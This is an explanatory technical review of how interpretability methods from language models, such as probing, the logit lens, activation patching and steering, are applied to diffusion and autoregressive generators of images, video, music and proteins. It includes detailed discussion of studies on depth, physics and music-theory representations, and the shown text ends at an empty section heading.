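# Interpretability methods for tracing and controlling concepts in image, audio, video and protein generators

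## How do these generators work, and which language-model methods are being tried on them?

An image, music, video or protein generator is a neural network that has learned from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind. It computes in layers, and the numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. A transformer, the architecture behind language models and most current generators, processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or slices of sound. Each layer has one activation vector for each token. Each token also has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output.

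People who study language models have developed ways to read concepts from these vectors and to change the output by editing them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers are now trying its methods on generators, and whether a method still works depends a good deal on how the generator makes its output.

### From a prompt to an image

When someone asks a diffusion model for "a red bicycle beside a stairwell", a separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion and its relatives typically use the encoders CLIP and T5, according to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026). Newer systems may use a full language model. *Lens* (2026) describes an image generator that takes its text features from GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters.

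The picture starts out as random noise. Most diffusion models work on a latent, a version of the image compressed by a variational autoencoder (VAE), rather than on pixels. In the first Stable Diffusion models, the VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position (*Generative Models*, 2026). This reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

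To train the network, developers take the clean latent x_0 of a real image, draw random noise e of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e

Here a_t sets how much of the image remains at noise level t, and s_t sets how much noise is added. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) uses a version in which the squares of a_t and s_t add up to one, so when a_t is 0.8, s_t is 0.6. The network predicts e from x_t, the noise level and the encoded prompt, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

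A prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the image, because the formula can be solved for the clean latent: estimated x_0 = (x_t − s_t × predicted e) / a_t. Researchers can therefore compute the network's current estimate of the image at any step. Early estimates are blurry because many different images are compatible with a very noisy latent, and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average.

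Flow-matching models, which include most recent generators, mix image and noise along a straight line (a_t = 1 − t and s_t = t). They predict the velocity, which *Loopy* (2026) writes as e − x_0. One can recover the estimated image from this prediction too, by subtracting t times the velocity from x_t.

Generation runs the process backwards. The network starts from pure noise, makes a prediction, uses it to remove part of the noise, and repeats. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) used 28 of these denoising steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

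Some parts of a picture can be read from a generator's activations earlier than others. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from activations at steps 6, 13 and 21. Its accuracy on scene layout, lighting and viewpoint rose little after step 6, while its accuracy on textures, clothing and colours rose much more. The evidence that some information is present by step 6 is firmer than the evidence that other information appears later, because wrong answers at step 6 may only mean that this language model failed to find information that was already there.

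### Guidance by the prompt

Left to itself, a diffusion model often follows its prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans introduced the usual remedy, classifier-free guidance. During training they replaced the condition (a class label in their experiments, a text prompt in today's systems) with an empty one in a random share of cases, so that one network learned to work with and without it. During generation the network runs both ways at every denoising step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

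e_guided = (1 + w) e_prompt − w e_empty

The same formula can be written as e_prompt + w (e_prompt − e_empty). The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and guidance adds w times that difference to e_prompt. A larger w gives images that fit the condition better but resemble one another more. Ho and Salimans could adjust this trade-off between quality and diversity by changing w.

Each step therefore has two sets of activations, and an experimenter has to choose which to use. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses activations only from the run with the prompt. The choice also changes the size of an intervention. If w = 4, shifting only the prompted prediction by d shifts the guided prediction by 5d, while shifting both predictions by d shifts the guided one by d. Two experiments that report the same strength can therefore differ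 fivefold in their effect on the image.

### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and autoregressive generators

The denoising network, or backbone, comes in two main designs. Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL use a U-Net, which passes the latent through convolutions that shrink the grid to a small middle block and then expand it again. The activations change shape along the way, so a vector from the middle block has no direct counterpart near the output.

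A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of identical blocks. Like a language model, it has a residual stream of constant width, which makes language-model methods easier to apply to it than to a U-Net. However, much of the published interpretability work on diffusion dates from when U-Nets were the usual architecture.

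DiTs also differ in how they process the prompt. In one design, each block has a cross-attention layer through which image tokens receive information from the encoded text. In the other, called a multimodal DiT or MM-DiT, each block processes text and image tokens together in one attention layer and updates both. Methods that edit cross-attention can't be used on an MM-DiT without being adapted, because it has no separate cross-attention layers.

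*Lens*, released in May 2026, is a current image generator that uses MM-DiT blocks. The video generator HunyuanVideo 1.5 also processes text and visual tokens together. According to *FrameForge* (2026), HunyuanVideo 1.5's VAE compresses height and width by a factor of 16 and time by a factor of 4. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 31 latent frames of 80 by 45 positions, or 111,600 positions in all. Each position covers a 16-by-16-pixel square over about four frames.

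For music, *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of DiTs that keep the separate cross-attention layer and a frozen text encoder. The autoencoder turns stereo sound into about 10.8 vectors per second, so each token covers roughly a tenth of a second. The length of the piece and the noise level enter separately, through numbers that rescale and shift the activations inside every block.

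Autoregressive generators produce tokens one at a time, each conditioned on those before it, as a language model does, instead of denoising. For sound, a codec first turns the waveform into tokens from a fixed list, and the generator learns to continue the sequence. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that most current music systems are based on either this design or latent diffusion. MusicGen is the standard open example, and its small version has 300 million parameters. Image researchers have adapted the idea to two dimensions. Infinity, a recent image generator, predicts a coarse version of the whole picture and then progressively finer ones. *ScaleErasure* (2026) describes this as a step from next-token to next-scale prediction.

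Some systems combine a language model with a DiT. According to the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), the language model in Alibaba's Qwen-Music generates 25 tokens for each second of a song. These tokens determine the song's sections and its arrangement of voices and instruments, and a DiT with 1.3 billion parameters then renders the sound. A researcher looking for the concept "chorus" in such a system therefore has two networks to search.

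Protein sequence models are closer to language models than any of these. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model treats each amino acid as a token from an alphabet of about twenty letters. Some protein models generate the chain from one end to the other. Others learn to fill in hidden positions from the surrounding ones, as the language model BERT does. Neither kind needs a VAE, and most take no text prompt. The sequence a model produces is easy to read, but determining what the protein does in a cell is difficult and requires an experiment or another predictive model.

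### Four methods from language models

Probing is the oldest of the four methods. A researcher runs many sentences through a language model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them. If a linear classifier can tell from the vector at "run" whether the word is a noun or a verb in that sentence, the layer contains this information in an accessible form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the peak of such studies to 2016–2019, when researchers tested for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. Probing needs labelled examples for every property, and it does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

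The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends with a matrix that turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every word piece in its vocabulary, and the lens applies that same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. With the prompt "The capital of Japan is", one might see vague candidates in the early layers, city names in the middle layers, and "Tokyo" near the last layer. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) notes that on easy inputs the right answer often appears early, so a system could stop there and skip the remaining computation.

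Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's output. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and again on "The capital of Norway is", then copies one activation from the Japan run into the matching place in the Norway run. If the answer changes from "Oslo" to "Tokyo", the copied activation carried the information needed to produce that answer. Repeating this for each layer and token shows where the fact passes through the model. A variant called causal tracing adds noise to the input, then restores one activation at a time. Lin and colleagues cite work of this kind that found that feed-forward layers in the middle of language models are crucial to recalling facts.

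Steering deliberately changes a model's output by altering its activations. To make replies more polite, for example, researchers can average the activations on fifty polite replies and on fifty blunt ones, then subtract the blunt average from the polite one to get a steering vector v. During generation, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The replies should become more polite, but if α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. In *DreamReader*, a toolkit for text-to-image models, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) took a direction from the activations for a single pair of prompts and used it to alter generated portraits.

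### What gets in the way

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to transfer language-model methods to these generators. Lin and colleagues conclude that the methods extend to multimodal models "with moderate adjustments". Prakash and colleagues find the transfer difficult because interpretability methods for diffusion systems are fragmented and tied to particular architectures. They call this fragmentation structural, since a diffusion system has several stages and many more places to intervene. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence in the survey by Lin and colleagues comes from models that take in images and answer in words, and these still work mostly like language models. The typical image, music or video generator differs from a language model in four ways.

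These generators have no output vocabulary of words. The last layer of a DiT produces noise or velocity for a patch of a latent, so the logit lens has no list of words to project onto. Researchers can decode the current estimate of the image instead, but it is a blur in the early steps. Yamamoto and colleagues gave the decoded image from step 6 to a visual question-answering model, which did much worse than their own model did from the activations at that step. Autoregressive generators do have a vocabulary, but it consists of codes for small pieces of sound or image, and nobody can read "code 417" as a concept.

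A diffusion model recomputes every position at every denoising step, whereas a language model runs once per new token and normally keeps what it computed for earlier tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks. With 28 steps, about 1,000 image tokens and two runs per step for guidance, it produces more than 1.3 million vectors per image, counting one per token per block. A probe that works at step 6 may fail at step 20. An edit at one step changes the latent that all later steps receive, and those steps may amplify the edit or undo its effects.

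Repeated denoising seems to make these methods harder to apply even when a model has a vocabulary. DiffusionGemma is a language model that generates text by denoising, so it has an ordinary vocabulary. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports difficulty getting the logit lens to work on the model's intermediate layers between denoising steps. The paper treats this as an open question and suggests that a trained version of the lens might work better, so this is only tentative evidence that repeated denoising is the problem.

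Concepts in these generators occupy regions of space or time, whereas the word "Japan" in a language model's input takes up only one token or a few. A bicycle may cover two hundred image patches, and a four-second guitar solo in Stable Audio 3 covers about 43 tokens that also carry the drums and bass. A probe for "bicycle" therefore needs labels that mark where the bicycle is. Activation patching is also harder, because if the bicycle is on the left in one run and on the right in the other, copying activations between matching positions can transfer background instead of the bicycle. Starting both runs from the same noise often keeps the layouts similar, but changing the prompt can still move objects.

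In a generator, the prompt enters through a separate text encoder, whereas in a language model the prompt and the answer form one sequence in one residual stream. The encoder does much of the processing before the first denoising step, so a researcher who studies only the backbone may be studying the wrong network. Lin and colleagues report a causal-tracing study of diffusion models that found visual concepts such as artistic style spread over many layers of the denoising network but localised in the text encoder. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow layer between encoder and backbone in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, through which the conditioning signal has to pass. This layer is a convenient place to intervene, and language models have no equivalent.

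But the prompt determines only part of a picture. In an example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter, though it didn't mention colour. The green came from the starting noise and from what the network had learned, so a search along the text channel will not find it. This fits their measurements, in which accuracy on details that the prompt specified stayed about level from step 6 to step 21, while accuracy on unspecified details tended to rise.

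### An early case: GAN Dissection

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) located concepts inside image generators and switched them on and off before the logit lens existed and before most work on patching in language models. It studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. These GANs turn a random vector into an image in a single pass and take no text prompt, so the study faced only two of the four obstacles, the lack of words and the spread of objects over space.

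Bau and colleagues dealt with both by using a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel of an image with a category such as tree, table or sky. They took one unit (one channel in a layer) at a time, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and marked the places where it exceeded a threshold. Then they compared the marked area with the area the segmentation model had labelled "table". The unit's score for tables is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union. One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or parts of tables. Units that matched objects clustered in the middle layers, while units in late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

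A match is only a correlation, so the group then forced units off (to zero) and on (to a fixed value typical of the object). They measured the effect as the average amount of the object with the units on, minus the average amount with them off. Since objects depended on several units together, an optimisation procedure picked the set with the largest effect. In the conference-room generator, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator had never learned to produce a conference room without chairs. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

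Switching units on had limits too. When the group activated the 20 door units on a building, they produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the wall, but activating them in the sky or on a tree produced nothing. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal, though Bau and colleagues could not explain how.

They also found 20 units linked to visible flaws, which took a person about ten minutes by eye. Switching those units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement didn't come from just any small cut. However, the group tested the images that most strongly activated the units linked to flaws, so the gain applies to those images.

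The dependence on a segmentation model is a more serious limitation. When human annotators described the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, they agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201, and 104 of its labels matched the humans' word. It could not label a unit that responded consistently to white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of the image, because the segmentation model had no category for them.

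## Can concepts be read from a generator's activations?

Bau and colleagues looked for concepts in single units. A probe can also find a concept spread across many units, because it computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. Researchers have used probes to look for depth in an image generator, speed and gravity in video generators, and notes and chords in music generators.

### Depth in Stable Diffusion

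Stable Diffusion 1 learned from flat images without depth data, yet its pictures usually look like consistent three-dimensional scenes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether the network represents depth internally. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and labelled the finished images with two existing vision models, one that marked the most prominent object and one that estimated the relative distance of every pixel. After discarding unsuitable images, such as distorted ones, they had 617 labelled images and kept 371 of them for testing. For each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step, they trained a separate linear probe to predict the label at every position from the activation there.

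Chen and colleagues scored the object probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85 in the U-Net's expanding half. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights reached at most 0.30, so the large number of activations available to the probes does not alone explain the high score.

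Another comparison shows what the denoising network contributes. Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a layer of the VAE, which receives the latent but not the denoiser's activations. At step 5 this probe scored 0.15, against 0.84 for the denoiser. By step 15 its score had risen to 0.71, because the object was now visible in the latent. The denoiser's contribution is therefore clearest in the early steps. The object's outline was readable at step 2, when the decoded picture still looked like noise and the vision model could not find an object in it.

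The group also tested whether the generator uses this information. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and altered the activations during the first five steps until the probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away both horizontally and vertically. The object in the finished picture then matched the new outline with a median Dice of 0.69, against 0.46 for a null baseline. Changes in later steps could not move the object effectively.

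### Ridge regression and its controls

Whether a pixel belongs to an object is a yes-or-no matter. Speed and gravity are numbers, and for these the usual probe is ridge regression. If h_i is the activation for example i and y_i is the true value, ridge regression chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

Σ (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred examples perfectly by exploiting coincidences. The score is R-squared:

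R² = 1 − Σ (y_i − predicted y_i)² / Σ (y_i − mean y)²

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does only as well as always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, applied this method to three video generators with unusually careful controls. They split the videos for each scenario into five groups, trained a probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. They kept all frames of a video in the same group because a probe might otherwise have identified a particular ball from its training frames and output a memorised speed.

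They also refitted every probe after shuffling the true values among the videos. A method that finds patterns even in random data would still have scored well. The average R² over these tests was −0.056, about what a useless probe would be expected to score on new videos.

These two checks are enough to show that the quantity can be read from the activations, but it may also be readable from the generator's input. Kneifl and colleagues gave each network a noisy version of a real video together with a clean first frame. When there is little noise, the ball's movement is easy to see in this input, so they fitted a second ridge probe to the input itself, averaged over the same positions. The activations of the generator Wan 2.1, averaged over the whole clip, predict the radius of a rolling ball with an R² of 0.98, but the input alone gives 0.94.

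The gap between the two probes shows that the transformer has done part of the work of computing gravity from the video, and has represented the result in a form that lets a weighted sum extract it. Kneifl and colleagues describe this gap as information that the transformer adds, but a network can't add information about a particular video that its input lacks. Anyone could work out the gravity from the original clip by tracking the ball from frame to frame.

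### Speed, momentum and gravity in three video generators

Kneifl and colleagues studied three diffusion transformers, the image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc. The simulator's values are exact, unlike the labels that Chen and colleagues took from other networks. The group encoded each video, mixed it with noise at six levels from 14% to 99%, ran the network once with an empty prompt, and recorded the residual stream.

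The table gives R² averaged over ten blocks for tokens on and around the ball, with equal parts image and noise. The score of the probe on the input is in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (rolling) | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Direction, x component (rolling) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Total momentum (collision) | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
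| Angle between the balls' paths (collision) | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Gravity (flight) | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle (flight) | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

Gravity is the most informative result because the input probe does badly on it even when there is hardly any noise, so the transformer must have combined positions from several moments. The simulator sampled gravity uniformly from 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared, weak enough to keep the ball in the air, so an R² of 0.92 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01 metres per second squared. For rolling speed, the input probe already achieves most of the score. For direction, the probe on Open-Sora's activations scores 0.87 and the input probe scores 0.88, so the result is not evidence that the transformer computes direction.

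When the input is 99% noise, probes on the input do no better than chance, but probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX can already recover a rolling ball's speed and direction precisely. Probes on Open-Sora's activations need a much cleaner input, and their scores rise only around the middle of the denoising process. In all three networks, speed and direction become readable within the first few blocks and remain readable through the last block.

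### Where the information sits

In the rolling and flight scenarios, the tokens on and around the ball make up only 1–2% of the clip, yet a probe on their average does better than a probe on the average of all tokens. For gravity, the whole-clip probe scores 0.13 for Wan, 0.23 for CogVideoX and 0.17 for Open-Sora, compared with the ball-token scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.61 in the table. Total momentum is an exception. For Wan, the probe scores 0.82 on the whole clip and 0.74 on the balls, which makes sense because total momentum is a property of the two balls together.

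To test whether any small patch would work as well, Kneifl and colleagues tried discs of the same size on the opposite side of the picture. A disc that mirrored the ball's movement still gave some information about direction, presumably because its position changed with the ball's. A disc that stayed in place gave much less.

The group then tested how well gravity can be predicted from a single moment. One frame of a real video isn't enough to infer gravity, because gravity affects how speed changes over time. The clean latent for one moment gives an R² of only 0.07–0.12, and even that is possible because the VAE packs about four frames into each latent frame. The activations at the same moment give 0.41–0.81. Attention has evidently gathered information from other moments and stored the result at the ball's tokens.

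This sharing extends across the impact in the collision videos, where each ball's speed beforehand is almost unrelated to its speed afterward. Tokens from before the impact still predict the later speed, scoring 80% as high as tokens from after the impact in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Attention in these networks covers the whole clip, so early tokens can draw on what happens at the end without any foresight.

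### Transfer to new scenes

A probe may rely on something specific to its training scene, such as how the ball looks against a wooden floor. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes on one scene and applied them to another. They replaced the floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a drinks can, the overhead camera with an oblique one, or two colliding balls with five.

Applied unchanged to the new scene, the probes mostly failed. The median R² was 0.16, and R² was negative in 26 of 57 tests. The predictions still tracked the true values, with a median correlation of 0.896, but the new scene had rescaled and shifted them. Keeping the probe's weights and fitting only a scale and an offset, using ten labelled videos from the new scene, raised the median R² to 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, close to their scores in the original scenes. Open-Sora reached only 0.295, compared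 with 0.842 in the original scenes.

In Wan and CogVideoX, the activation-space direction for speed or heading is largely the same from scene to scene, but reading actual values from a new scene still requires a few labelled examples. Probe performance fell most when the viewpoint changed. Probes on the whole-clip average still worked with the drinks can but failed under every other change, even after recalibration.

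### Making the ball roll the other way

To test whether these networks use the information the probes find, Kneifl and colleagues took 52 random seeds from which each model generated a ball rolling left. They reran the same seeds while pushing the activations towards "right". In one block, during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they rotated each token's activation about a quarter of the way towards the probe's weight vector for that token. A separate segmentation model tracked the ball in the finished video.

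The ball rolled right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Changing the prompt to say that the ball leaves by the right edge achieved this in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of cases. Pushing the activations the opposite way never did. (Some of these percentages, including Wan's 45%, do not match a whole number out of 52, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

This is good evidence that the probe's direction has a causal effect, since random damage would be unlikely to send balls right under one push and never under the opposite push. But the push does cause damage. When Kneifl and colleagues pushed towards "left", the way the ball was already going, the tracker detected it rolling left in only 77% of videos for Wan, 50% for CogVideoX and 33% for Open-Sora. In the rest, the motion was too unclear to classify, and flip rates alone don't count these failures.

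The probes that read the ball's direction best were useless for steering it. A probe on averaged activations yields a single vector, which has to be added at every token. Adding it weakly did not change the ball's direction, and adding it strongly blurred the picture or made the whole scene drift before the ball turned. The ball occupies only a few tokens, so a useful change to the activations is large at those tokens and close to zero elsewhere. The group estimates that averaging keeps about 3% of that change's squared size and applies most of what remains to the floor.

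The alternative is a probe with a separate weight vector for every token. Wan has 32,760 tokens per clip, and the rolling scenario has only 200 videos for learning all those weights. This works for left versus right because the contrast is simple. For speed, gravity and the other quantities, these large probes failed, and the averaged probes that did predict them could not steer. Steering only the tokens on the ball might solve the problem, but the ball's position is not known in advance during generation.

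How the outcome is measured also matters. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered VideoMAE, a network that encodes videos but doesn't generate them. A probe at layer 5 distinguished physically possible from impossible videos with 70.1% accuracy. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations drove the estimated probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it drove the probability to 0. This result was nearly guaranteed by arithmetic, because the same probe at the same layer measured it. Alam also found that steering at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and took this as a sign that the physics is localised in layer 5 and earlier. But a change at a later layer cannot alter what a probe measures at layer 5. The rolling-ball test avoids this circularity because a different network evaluated the video itself.

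### Readable layers and influential layers

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that a layer from which a concept is easy to read is often not a good place to intervene. They studied smaller generators (Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, and CogVideoX and LTX-Video with 2 billion each) on two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. Both contain matched videos of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

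To obtain activations for these videos, the group encoded each one and ran the sampler backwards, following the network's predicted velocity from the clean latent to noise in 100 steps. They then averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe for each block. Halfway between the clean latent and noise, the probes on Wan reached an average accuracy of 81.27%, while probes on the VAE latents stayed at chance (50%). The best blocks were in the middle or later part of each network, such as block 22 of 30 in Wan.

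Esmati and colleagues tested causality with a method related to activation patching. They generated a video, then generated it again from the same starting noise while adding random noise to one block's output at every step. They inverted the new video and measured how much the probe's plausibility score fell. Adding noise to blocks 0–8 had the greatest effect in Wan. In CogVideoX the first few blocks mattered most, and in LTX-Video the early and late blocks mattered more than the middle ones. They conclude that the networks establish physical structure early and that it becomes easy to read only later.

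The early blocks may compute physics, but damage to an early block also passes through every later block, so it has more chances to spoil the video regardless of what the early block does. A probe scored the damage, and it may have counted blurred or broken frames as impossible physics. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the early blocks compute physics, though it does show that probe accuracy alone is not enough to choose where to intervene.

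The group also argues that activations should be collected along the exact path the model would follow, because the physical information lies on that path and adding random noise to a clean latent departs from it. When they inverted videos in 20 steps instead of 100, the reconstructed videos still looked good, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Kneifl and colleagues added random noise to clean latents and still read speed with an R² of 0.98. The two studies used different targets and models, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy is that coarse inversion produces latents unlike those the network was trained on, whereas mixing a video with random noise reproduces the training conditions.

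### Generators against encoders

Esmati and colleagues also compared the generators with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, two families of encoders that turn videos into representations for other tasks. V-JEPA learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE learns by reconstructing the hidden parts themselves. On average, all three generators beat every encoder. Wan scored 81.27%, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2.

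*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking. It compares the generator LTX-Video, mainly the 13-billion-parameter version, with the same two families of encoders. The probes were a linear probe, a small neural network and an attentive probe. The first two receive the average over all tokens. The attentive probe is a small transformer that receives the tokens individually and can compare them across time.

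The benchmarks were IntPhys 2 and a set of minimal video pairs called MVP. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. A random ranking would do this one time in six. On MVP, the probe has to classify both videos of a pair correctly. The table gives the best result for each family, in per cent.

| Probe | IntPhys 2: V-JEPA | IntPhys 2: VideoMAE | IntPhys 2: LTX-Video | MVP: V-JEPA | MVP: VideoMAE | MVP: LTX-Video |
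|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.4 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 36.0 | 50.2 |
| Small neural network | 54.2 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Attentive | 66.0 | 73.9 | 48.4 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 |

The results conflict much less in the first row, which uses a linear probe on averaged tokens, as Esmati and colleagues did. There, the generator matches the encoders on IntPhys 2 and is slightly ahead on MVP. The encoders lead clearly on both benchmarks only when the probe is itself a transformer. The choice of videos can't explain the conflict, because 2,729 of the 4,943 MVP pairs come from InfLevel. Esmati and colleagues also found generators and encoders roughly equal on IntPhys 2, with all of them scoring between about 55% and 68% when judging one video at a time.

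An attentive probe can do more computation than a linear one, so its score reflects both what the network has computed and what the probe can derive from the tokens. Punzo and colleagues used random labels to check that the probe wasn't just memorising, and its MVP score fell to between 9% and 17%. When they shuffled the video frames, the MVP score fell by 49 points for LTX-Video and 23 for the original V-JEPA, so the generator's result depended more on the order of events.

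Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Punzo and colleagues used clips of 16 frames, the length VideoMAE expects, while Esmati and colleagues gave the generators 81 or 97 frames. Esmati and colleagues averaged accuracy over all blocks, which favours networks whose signal extends over many layers, whereas Punzo and colleagues reported the best layer. Punzo and colleagues' IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, so each scene changes accuracy by about two percentage points, and small gaps on that test mean little.

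On this evidence, physical plausibility is about as easy to read linearly from a generator as from an encoder, but a small transformer can extract more from the encoders' separate tokens than from the generators'. Both linear comparisons may underrate all the networks because they average over the whole clip. In the study of rolling and flying balls, such averaging cut Wan's score for gravity from 0.92 to 0.13.

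### Notes, chords and keys

Music is well suited to this question because researchers can synthesise examples with exact labels. For *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) built datasets for tempo, time signature, notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions. Each dataset varies one concept and holds other musical features steady, so that a probe can't identify the chord from the style of the piece. The tonal examples use 92 instruments. The researchers ran four-second clips through the autoregressive generators Jukebox and MusicGen, averaged the activations over time, and trained a small neural network on them as a probe. For tempo, they trained the probe on the middle of the range and tested it on faster and slower clips.

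The probes detected the concepts in both generators, though how well depended on the model's size and the layer. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained probes on standard audio features. Probes trained on the chromagram, which measures a sound's energy in each of the twelve pitch classes, detected notes, scales and chords better than probes trained on MusicGen's activations. For these concepts, the activations therefore have no advantage over simple signal processing.

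*Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) reports that, in transformers that compose written notes instead of sound, different concepts are best read from different layers. Linear probes on chorales told major from minor with 82.1% accuracy around layers 8 and 9, compared with 50% by chance. The exact key, one of 18, became readable in later layers, with accuracy reaching 65.5% at layer 15.

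Such a result leaves open whether the network represents the key itself. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) shows that a simple hand-written rule can determine the key from the chords a music model represents. A linear probe can learn a similar rule, so it may predict the key even if the network represents only chords. The physics probes are similarly ambiguous. Momentum and kinetic energy have a correlation of 0.85 in the videos of Kneifl and colleagues, so a probe trained to predict one may be detecting the other.

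## What replaces the logit lens when the output is not words?

A probe can only find properties that someone has labelled in advance. The logit lens needs no labels, because it shows whichever words an activation already favours, and it needs no training. Both advantages depend on how a language model produces its output.

### Why the lens works on a language model

If h_0 is a token's vector in the residual stream before the first layer, and d_1, d_2 and so on are the outputs that the layers add to it, the vector after layer l is

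h_l = h_0 + d_1 + … + d_l

To score the word pieces, the model normalises the last vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each word piece. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The lens's reading of layer l is therefore

p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Apart from the rescaling, the layers' contributions to a word's score add up. If the starting vector contributes 0.5 to the score of "Tokyo" and three layers contribute 0.5, 1 and 4, the lens gives "Tokyo" scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 6. Researchers can also multiply W by the output of a single layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this identifies the layer that added the answer to the stream, not just the layer where it became visible.

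However, training only requires the last vector to suit W. A middle layer may hold the same information in a different format, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a small trained linear map for each layer to convert its vectors into the last layer's format. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer language model. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked word pieces that were correct.

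| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 (last) | 39.0 | 39.0 |

A word that is readable at some layer may still play no part in the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) tests a language model on questions that require it to recall one fact to reach another. The intermediate fact is readable at two tokens, but editing the activations shows that the model uses it at only one of them. Conversely, according to *PatchLens* (2026), information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

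### What carries over to a diffusion transformer

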